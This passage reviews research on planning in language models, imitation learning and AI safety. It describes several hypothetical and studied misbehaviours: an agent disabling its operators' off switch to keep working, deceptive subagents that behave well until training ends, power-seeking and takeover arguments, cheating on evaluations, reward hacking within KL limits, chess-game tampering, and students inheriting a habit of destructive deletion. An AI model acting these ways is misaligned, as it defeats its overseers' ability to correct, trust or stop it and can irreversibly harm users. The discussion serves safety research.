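More recent work also supports the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) uses the internal states of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to predict up to five tokens ahead. Features that seemed to result from pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that directly help predict the next token. Ma and Rui trained probes on general text as a control for their rhyme experiment, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

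How much a language model prepares for later outputs seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on strings from an artificial grammar with models trained on path-finding. Before an output, the grammar models' computation mostly concerned the next few tokens, while the path-finding models' computation contained much more information about later steps. Planning in language models is therefore best studied in text that is hard to write without it, such as rhyming verse.

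### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that made sense and rhymed.

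Researchers trained a second network to reproduce a language model's internal computations using 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of a poem's first line, before the model had written any of the second.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem, "green" became a likely last word. This second change had an effect only at the line break token.

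The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" halfway through the line. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes improvises or because their features did not capture the plan. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present cases where it had worked.

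Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly looks ahead and holds two possible endings at once. Lindsey and colleagues did not show it working out where each ending would lead and rejecting one for that reason, so the experiment does not demonstrate learned planning as defined here. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of copying, because the model went through further training after pretraining.

### Rhymes in open models

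In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme in "-ing" into one in "-ight", for example, they averaged a model's internal states over 85 first lines with each rhyme and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the state at one token near the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

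The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In one couplet, Gemma2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with the vector added it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for altered lines as for unaltered ones.

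Some of these models had only been pretrained. They generally rhymed less well than the versions with further training but showed the same effects, so learning to copy text is enough to produce some look-ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In their account, the model starts the second line of a couplet with little planning, then attends to the end of the first line and picks up the rhyme there when the second line is nearly finished. When they altered the rhyme features at that point, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

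The difference may come partly from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could hide small differences between the lines. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but a model can pass it by arranging only the last few words. After "sun and", for instance, "rain" is easy to guess. In four couplets by Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced 59 to 93 per cent of the change in the next word to two attention heads, which usually matter only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in their larger models that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Much of the evidence from open models therefore fits a plan for a phrase better than a plan for a whole line.

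Changing the model's state at the last word of the first line may also only change which rhyme it looks up later. Changing it at the line break is a stricter test, and few models pass it. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui's patches there, described earlier, changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and never in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2B completes such couplets by improvising.

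Larger models don't always plan their rhymes, but within a model family, size does help with simpler tasks. In Hanna and Ameisen's test of "a" and "an", the two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was required, and the models in between improved steadily with size. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". Strengthening the features for the planned word fivefold made the middle-sized models much more likely to write "an", so the right mechanism was present but was often too weakly active. Maar and colleagues could shift the choice of article in all 23 of their models, which also suggests that a weak form of look-ahead is common.

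Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after exhausting simpler ways of reducing its loss. They also think next-token training weakens the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" as its next input. Both suggestions agree with Vendrov's view that training produces heuristics rather than planning wherever heuristics work well enough.

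### Planning several steps in one pass

A rhyme gives the model one goal, and reaching it takes few decisions. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested longer plans by giving language models path-finding problems on graphs and making them answer in a single forward pass. In training, they saw only the final answers, so they had to discover a method themselves. Tiny transformers trained from scratch could plan three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could plan five. GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

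A huge increase in model size therefore added only a few steps. But once a model had found a method, it could use that method on problems that needed up to eight steps, more than in the problems it could learn from directly. Xu concludes that discovering a strategy and carrying it out are separate abilities. The small graph-searching transformers described earlier reached 12 steps when their training problems suited the method, so the data may limit discovery as much as the network does. Another remedy is to show the student the intermediate steps.

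### Copying written reasoning

Developers often have a strong model solve problems in writing, then train a smaller model to predict the whole record. Unlike most published text, this record includes at least some of the deliberation that led to the answer.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that copying a stronger model's solutions can improve a relatively small model's reasoning more than reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the small model for its own solutions. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means further training on examples of correct outputs.) This is probably because RL can only reinforce solutions that the small model sometimes finds, while the stronger model's solutions include some that the small model would never find. The Sokoban agents trained on few levels also had difficulty finding solutions for themselves.

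The advantage may disappear when the rules change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares models trained by reward with models trained only to copy correct answers, using a street-navigation task and an arithmetic card game. The reward-trained models coped with new rules and with images unlike those in training, while the others kept following the old rules and had trouble with the new images.

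This is evidence against the idea that copying solutions teaches a general method, but the reward-trained models had also started by copying. The researchers found that the models needed this stage to keep their answers in a stable format. The copied answers also all followed one set of rules, so nothing in them distinguished a rule that might change from a fixed part of the task. The student in the ring maze has the same problem before anyone adds a wall. Examples under several sets of rules might have taught the copying models to read the rules and apply them.

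As with written searches, a student may copy the form of reasoning without relying on it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer frequently wrote reasoning that justified it. The models had apparently selected the answer before writing the steps that were supposed to lead to it.

### Copying agents at work

An agent is a language model that acts over many turns, for example by typing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. Records of this work can contain a lot of planning. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), the teacher models write an analysis and a plan on every turn before giving their commands, and the student models train on these records.

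Training on more of each record doesn't always produce a better student. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) varied how many tokens of each record their students trained on. Students trained on 12,000 tokens per record solved more tasks than those trained on 16,000 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Students trained on short extracts gave up too early, those trained on medium-length extracts often recovered from their errors, and those trained on the longest extracts persisted too long.

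The students' stopping habits depended on how much of the record they had seen, whereas a planner would continue only while it expected further work to help. This suggests that the students had copied a pattern of behaviour without the judgement behind it, although a planner that badly misjudged its chances could behave the same way.

Dang and colleagues got better results by selecting the long material used for training. They trained a student on short openings first, then only on the continuations to which it already assigned the highest probability. With extracts of up to 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts from 9 to 14. The graph experiments are consistent with this, since problems too large for a network made it more likely to rely on a heuristic.

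*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that recorded work covers only the situations the teacher got into. The student driver that strays from its lane has the same problem, and researchers who train agents are adopting remedies similar to DAgger. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a student begins each task and a stronger model takes over partway through. The student then trains on the stronger model's part of the successful attempts.

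*Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) gives results for another method of this kind, in which the teacher guides the student on the student's own attempts. The tasks come from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. The student has three billion parameters, and the teacher has seven billion and was trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed.

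| | Familiar settings | New settings | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 12.9 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Student after distillation | 40.4 | 36.3 | 6.3 |
| Teacher | 71.4 | 72.4 | 16.5 |

The student's success rate fell by about a tenth in new settings, while the teacher's did not fall. On hard tasks, the student's success rate was 16 per cent of its rate in familiar settings, compared with 23 per cent for the teacher. Most of what the student learned therefore carried over to new settings, and its sharp drop on hard tasks was largely similar to the teacher's. The remaining difference could come from the student's smaller size as well as from copying.

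Other studies test students on a different benchmark. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, as its out-of-distribution test. This is a useful check on whether training for one kind of work helps with another, but a new benchmark changes the subject, the length of the tasks and which habits are useful at once. To tell a planner from a set of heuristics, researchers would need tasks on which the two would make different choices, like the mazes selected for the mice.

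### Sixteen-hour tasks

Deployed AI agents can now complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, it estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

METR can't measure much beyond that. In January, METR (2026) warned that its collection already had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's published results. The same summary gives three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers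 none of the three robust.

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can finish half the time, not how far ahead the model considers consequences. Suppose a 16-hour task consists of 192 five-minute steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99.64 per cent of the time will succeed in half of its attempts, even if it never considers anything beyond the current step. Halving its error rate would double its time horizon. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes could be less reliable on each step and do just as well. Some long tasks depend on early choices whose effects appear hours later, but the overall figure doesn't separate these from tasks that mainly require care.

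Even if a current model clearly plans, it may not have learned to do so by copying, because developers also train these models by reward. Reward training can favour a choice whose benefit comes many steps later, as it did in Sokoban. Hanna and Ameisen expect reward training to create more pressure to plan than pretraining does, because when a model learns from its own attempts, its earlier choices affect how well it does later.

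The planning may also happen outside the forward pass, in the model's written reasoning or in its tools. An agent can run a program instead of predicting its result, or give a route-finding problem to an ordinary search program. A frontier model's training data may also already contain something close to the task that METR sets it. In the recipe experiments, by contrast, the researchers knew which plan lengths each student was trained on, so they could tell when it had gone beyond its examples.

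## Whether a copied planner could pursue the wrong goal or horizon

If a network does learn to plan by copying a planner, it may still lack its teacher's limits, as Krueger warned in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. It might have no limit on how far ahead it plans or on how much of something it pursues. Krueger later said he expected such a network to plan better than people do, because planning without limits is presumably simpler to describe.

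### Why a longer horizon changes the plan

Some steps help with almost any goal, but only after a delay. Suppose a planner completes one unit of work a day, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that its operators switch it off for good. It could instead spend 30 days disabling the switch. It would do no work during that time, and the operators could still switch it off, but afterwards nobody could.

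If the planner counts only the work it does in the next 30 days, disabling the switch is pointless. Over a whole year, working normally yields about 96 units on average, while disabling the switch first yields 248. The goal is the same in both cases and doesn't mention the switch, but disabling it is better for any horizon longer than about 126 days.

Giving the planner a limited goal can also remove its incentive to disable the switch. Suppose it has a year but its only goal is to finish one job. For a 20-day job, its chance of success is 82 per cent if it starts at once and 74 per cent if it disables the switch first. For a 40-day job, the chances are 67 and 74 per cent. The limit therefore protects the operators only when the job takes less time than disabling the switch.

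Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, cite a more general theorem that reward-maximising policies tend to seek power, defined as the ability to achieve a goal picked at random. They also cite a more general argument that an agent can make maximum long-term reward nearly certain only by gaining extensive control over threats to itself, including people.

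Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that long-term planners in general, not just those trained by reward, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They doubt that tests would reveal this incentive in a sufficiently capable agent, and they want governments to stop developers from building such agents.

### How many decisions it takes to rule this out

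The earlier comparison in bits also applies to horizons. Suppose two descriptions of a teacher are identical except that one includes a horizon, which takes 10 extra bits to state. A preference for short descriptions then favours the planner without a horizon by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

Suppose the teacher had a chance to do something like disable the switch but carried on working instead. The planner with a horizon predicts this almost with certainty, while the one without gives it a probability of 1 per cent. Each such decision adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the unbounded planner's log loss.

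| Decisions of this kind in the data | Bits lost by the unbounded planner | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the unbounded planner |
| 1 | 6.6 | 10 to 1 for the unbounded planner |
| 2 | 13.3 | 10 to 1 for the bounded planner |
| 3 | 19.9 | 1,000 to 1 for the bounded planner |

Two decisions are enough if they distinguish the two planners. Even if the horizon took 100 bits to state, 16 such decisions would be enough. Decisions that both planners predict equally well don't change the odds. For example, if both give the same probability to the teacher buying bread at the nearest shop, a million such purchases would leave the odds at 1,000 to one.

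The student's goal can also be ambiguous. In the ring-shaped maze, the goal was always in the bottom right corner, so a student that plans to reach the corner makes the same moves as one that plans to reach the goal. A single example with the goal elsewhere could distinguish them.

In the exchange about harmless mistakes, Krueger's critic thought that a student with slightly wrong goals would not be catastrophic, because human-like planning towards roughly human goals looks nothing like taking over the world. This is reasonable if the student keeps the teacher's limits. The planner in the example has no reason to disable the switch if its horizon is 30 days, whatever its work is, but it does have a reason if its horizon is unlimited, even if its idea of the work is almost exactly right. A wrong goal is therefore much more dangerous when the horizon limit is also missing.

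### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) argue that human data rule out the dangerous planner. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, but an advanced imitator will probably imitate them well.

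The first of their three points against Krueger is that human behaviour doesn't look like optimal planning in the sense that matters here. Even careful work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to be sure of success. They think Krueger's argument relies on two incompatible ideas of competence. Competence has to mean ordinary good work to fit the data, but it has to mean gaining control of everything to be dangerous.

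Their second point is that a student has reason not to conclude that people plan optimally in situations where a person happened to do exactly what an optimal planner would have done. The student has to explain the whole dataset, and an explanation in which people plan optimally in a few special contexts and in their usual way in the rest would be cumbersome.

Finally, they consider a student that learns something close to human planning, but not exactly it. Training scores a model on its own predictions, not on its similarity to a better model. If a small change would turn unlimited planning into human planning and improve the predictions, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

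A reader on an online forum agreed with the paper's conclusion but not with its main evidence. The reader pointed out that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. An unbounded planner with an ordinary person's abilities would have failed too, so the lack of a takeover is very weak evidence. The useful evidence comes from smaller choices, in which people could have gained more power and didn't try.

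Someone defending the paper suggested such a case, in which a person given $10 million will usually invest it safely and not take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The first reader thought at least a tenth of people would want $10 trillion without others' consent if they could get it.

Even if that is right, most of the evidence favours human limits. Suppose that nine people in ten turn down such a chance, that a model of human planning predicts exactly this, and that an unbounded planner would turn it down only 1 per cent of the time. Each refusal is then 6.5 bits of evidence against the unbounded planner and each acceptance is 3.3 bits in its favour, which averages 5.5 bits against it per person. But a student that copied this population accurately would try to get the money one time in ten. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitators are unlikely to cause extinction, and a faithful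 copy of a person could do considerable lesser harm.

Krueger had also questioned whether imitation would be good enough. Replying to a similar argument in 2019, he said it was unrealistic to assume that an ideal judge couldn't tell the imitator from a person. He was concerned with the systems people might actually build in the coming decades.

### Whether planning comes before its limits

The bit count describes an ideal predictor, which drops the unbounded-planner hypothesis after seeing a few decisions. Krueger's main reply is that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the person's limits. He also expects it to memorise cases that don't fit what it has learned so far.

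How long this stage lasts would depend on how often the training data include decisions that distinguish the two planners. If one decision in 100,000 distinguishes them, leaving out the horizon adds 0.00007 bits per decision to the average loss. An ideal predictor would need only two such decisions to tell the planners apart, but gradient descent reduces the average loss, so it might correct many larger errors first. The network might also memorise the few exceptions and keep planning without a horizon everywhere else, as the path-star networks memorised their training graphs.

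A network that plans without limits can do little harm while it trains on recorded decisions, because nobody carries out its predictions. It would become dangerous if developers stopped training while it still planned this way, or if it never learned the limits that apply in some situation missing from the data.

None of the training experiments described earlier looked for this order of learning, and their students tended to have horizons that were too short. A network with a fixed number of layers already has a limited horizon, because looking further ahead takes more computation. This weakens Krueger's assumption that unlimited planning is simpler, which fits computer programs better, since a program without a horizon needs one less instruction.

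A network that simulates only a few steps ahead could still pursue the wrong goal or horizon, because a planner can give weight to distant results without simulating every step on the way. A person can decide to save for a pension without imagining each day until retirement. A network could do something similar by using stored estimates of long-run value or by reasoning in writing.

### Whether something inside the imitator could act for itself

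Cohen and Hutter also respond to arguments that part of an imitator could take over its behaviour. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that an imitator which can simulate people working out how to reach their goals must have that ability itself. The worry is that the part of the network with this ability would then discover that controlling people is the best way to reach its own goals.

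Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Suppose the imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments. The simulation produces a list of keystrokes, which is only a set of values in the memory of the machine running it. To act on the world directly, the simulated planner would have to treat writing those values as its actions and choose them for their real effects. Predicting the person doesn't require this, because the person was choosing which emails to send and which payments to make.

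This is a good answer to the claim that simulated reasoning would act by itself. It is less reassuring about an imitator that developers use as an agent, because the software around it sends the emails that the imitator predicts a person would send. The outcome then depends on whether the simulated person has the real person's limits, which is Krueger's original question.

In another argument, Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent predicts that training will change it if it behaves badly, so it behaves well until training ends and then pursues its goal. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues claim only that this could happen, and that their examples involve training by reward. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument to imitation and give two reasons for doubt.

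First, they see no reason why the subagent would believe that its choices affect anything after the current prediction. It exists only because it helps the network predict people, and it can do that while treating the network's computation as its whole world. It has never observed the network affecting anything outside. They similarly reject the idea that the part of a network that directs its attention would seek control over people, since its goal of making the next prediction accurate is short-term.

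This point may be weaker for language models, whose training text can include descriptions of how developers train and use such models. Cohen and Hutter argue, however, that even a complete description of the Earth does not specify what would happen if the subagent made a different choice. The subagent would also need a model of how its possible choices affect the world, and nothing in training rewards it for having one.

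Second, they argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do. During training, the subagent can only help by approving that answer every time, and a constant "yes" would work just as well. Gradient descent should therefore repurpose the subagent's weights for something more useful.

The subagent might instead share its weights with the part that imitates people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its later training includes only pictures, it gradually gets worse at naming artists, because the shared weights adapt to pictures. Similarly, a student that plans in order to predict a planner would keep its ability to plan, because every prediction uses it, but should lose any separate procedure for deciding whether to imitate.

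Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive because it depends on the design of the network, and networks that reuse the same weights in several places complicate it. They are more confident in arguments that don't depend on such details.

### When the teacher is a superhuman agent

The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that infers it is writing the story of a superintelligent AI, and so does what such an AI would do. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would still be copying a human author. Human authors can describe an AI taking over a fictional world, but they don't know how to take over the real one, so their stories don't contain a working plan.

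This reply fails if the records come from a superhuman agent that does know. Cohen and Hutter make their case only for learners that imitate people and don't discuss learners that imitate superhuman agents. In their conclusion, they contrast imitators with agents that developers train to be as competent as possible over the long term, and they consider those agents an extinction risk.

Their arguments about fitting the whole dataset and correcting near misses still apply to such a teacher, but they now count against safety, because a better imitation brings the student closer to the dangerous behaviour. If the teacher plans without a horizon and disables its switch whenever it can, a bounded planner needs extra bits to account for each of those decisions, and training will tend to correct a student that stops too soon.

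One of their replies to Krueger is also no longer convincing when the teacher is a superhuman agent. They doubted that anyone could assemble a dataset of only optimal decisions, because people can't recognise which decisions are optimal. With a superhuman teacher, the developers can record the agent's decisions without having to judge them.

The concern is about teachers that are highly capable, act in the real world and have goals that extend far into the future. Superhuman skill alone isn't dangerous. A chess program plays far better than any person, but its goal ends with the game and its only actions are chess moves, so a student that copied it perfectly would have no reason to gain resources.

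A student may also lack the teacher's ability, since the theoretical limits and experiments described earlier suggest that a small network often can't carry out the search behind its teacher's hardest decisions. It might then have the teacher's goal without the skill to pursue it. If the teacher's records contain only harmless work, they may look the same whether its horizon is long or short. Researchers have begun to test which of a teacher's traits pass to its student in such cases.

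Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents. Their argument supports this only for systems that imitate people. If a rule exempted every system that learns by imitation, a developer could train a dangerous planner by reward, train a new network to imitate it, and claim the exemption for the new network.

### Staying close to an imitator is not enough

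Many language models learn first by imitation and then by reward. To stop reward training from producing strange behaviour, developers often penalise the model for moving away from the version trained only by imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty may not stop the model from doing things that the teacher it imitated wouldn't do.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the actions the model takes, where p is the model's probability for an action and q is the imitator's. If the model always takes an action that the imitator gives a 1 per cent probability, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this equals the 6.6 bits in the earlier example.

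The penalty measures the model's distance from the imitator, but its distance from the teacher is what matters. If the imitator gives a small probability to an action the teacher would never take, the model can match the imitator exactly and still take that action.

Cohen and colleagues prove a result about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the teacher's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then searches for the actions with the highest reward. If the twin's extra instructions take 30 bits, it starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't lower that fraction, because the two make the same predictions until then.

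The imitator by itself would almost never behave like a twin, which fits Cohen and Hutter's view that a model with special contexts is cumbersome and therefore unlikely. But reward training favours whatever behaviour scores best within the limit on divergence. After the event, the model can adopt the twin's behaviour with a total divergence of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it acts. If developers allow a tenth of a bit per word, the total allowance reaches 30 bits within 300 words.

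More training data hardly helps, because it rules out only the twins whose events have already happened, and simple events keep happening for the first time. The researchers prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

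They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent based on the model played a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens, and another copy of the model played the pupil. The agent earned up to one point for each of the pupil's replies, depending on how positive a separate program rated it. The agent's total divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

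When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then gave empty replies too, which the program scored as neutral, worth half a point each. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added very little. When allowed 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of them on the same strategy, with moderate success.

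A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The agent probably diverged further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

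The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that reward training can find simple behaviour that has low divergence but is unlike the teacher's. It doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, and the theorem's most worrying conclusion depends on this. The researchers also acknowledge that the model and its reward training were too weak to test the full result.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) propose a remedy in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the teacher's behavior and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the teacher what to do. Suppose one explanation assigns probability 0.9 to the teacher continuing to work and 0.1 to calling a colleague, while another assigns 0.2 to working and 0.8 to disabling the switch. The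 imitator then works with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.8. It never disables the switch by itself, because the first explanation gives that action probability zero.

As long as the true explanation stays in the set, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the teacher would. A reward-trained model that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the teacher. The imitator also queries the teacher less and less often.

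Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the method could hold back systems that ought to outperform their teachers. The guarantee also depends on the teacher, which Cohen and colleagues assume people can trust to avoid the particular outcome they fear. If the teacher would disable the switch, its imitator may do so too.

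## What students inherit from their teachers, and what follows for safety practice

### Skill without the intended goal

An agent can keep its abilities in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

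They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from ordinary failures in which the agent dies or gets stuck. An agent meets their definition if it earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and its moves fit the pursuit of some other reward better than they fit an arbitrary policy. Because the definition covers only behaviour, an agent that follows the rule "keep right" could satisfy it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent plans towards a wrong goal.

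The earlier comparison in bits suggested that an ideal predictor needs only a few informative examples to identify the right goal, but these networks needed more. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels helped a great deal, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze experiment, by contrast, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide even when the researchers spread the cheese over a small region around it. It stopped only when the region was quite large. This gives some support to Krueger's reply that a network can keep a wrong goal after its data have ruled that goal out.

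In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to planners, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although the spare keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a step towards the goal but had become something like a goal itself, and the worry about disabling a switch has the same form.

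These agents all learned from reward, but a student that copied a coin-seeking planner on the original levels would face the same ambiguity as the student in the ring maze, where the goal was always in one corner.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a language model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a second copy of the original model on the rest. In some cases, this student names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before this training.

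A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. Both weights start at zero. The model's output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for cats is b. The teacher has a = 0 and b = 1, so its number output is 1. If the student trains only on that output, gradient descent raises a and b equally, because they affect the output equally, and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's numbers and has half the teacher's preference for cats. In a model with a different design, the weights that produce the numbers might not affect its preference for cats, which would explain why the effect appears mainly when teacher and student share a starting point.

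Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student has the teacher's starting weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) restates this result. The theorem gives only the direction of that one step, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait after thousands of steps.

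Nief and colleagues found that the student often doesn't pick up the teacher's trait. The experiments they examined use LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. Transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when its instructions matched those used in training, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. When the instructions said "ChatGPT" instead of "Qwen", the student named wolves in 20 per cent of its answers.

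*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports the effect only under low-rank training. It proposes that the student learns to add a fixed vector to its activations, much like the vector that made Leela's chess network play less safely. If this fully explained the effect, subliminal learning could pass on a general inclination but would be unlikely to pass on a skill.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher model could pass a skill to a student through unrelated training data. The researchers generated a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. They trained the teacher on 50,000 examples of this task, until it predicted 92 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The student never saw the task. It trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions and its continuations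 of word lists, from which the researchers had removed all digits and related words. The student then predicted 38 per cent of the variation, compared with 27 per cent for the best linear formula fitted to the real examples. The effect was similar but weaker with two other random networks.

The student learned this only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. When it trained on the tokens the teacher had chosen, it learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers were no more accurate than guessing the average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes full probabilities as a richer channel for such transfer.

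A fixed vector doesn't fully explain the result. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one directly for the task, and it matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs outside the training range it predicted 11 per cent of the variation, compared with the student's 29 per cent.

The same researchers passed a conditional habit from a teacher to a student trained on number sequences. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have little chance of noticing the habit.

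In the last experiment, a teacher steered with a cheating vector played against a chess engine that it could beat only by tampering with the game. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to tamper in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers without the vector. All these students were trained with LoRA, so the results don't conflict with the finding that the effect disappears when training can change every weight.

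### Agents that inherit a habit of deleting

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) used training data closer to ordinary practice than number sequences. They trained a teacher to deal with problems by deleting files and accounts, then recorded it doing harmless jobs such as listing directories. They threw out every record that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest.

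On tasks where deleting and archiving were both reasonable, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across three training runs, so the average is uncertain. When the agents could look around before acting and their commands took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of its attempts, compared with 6.4 per cent for the original model.

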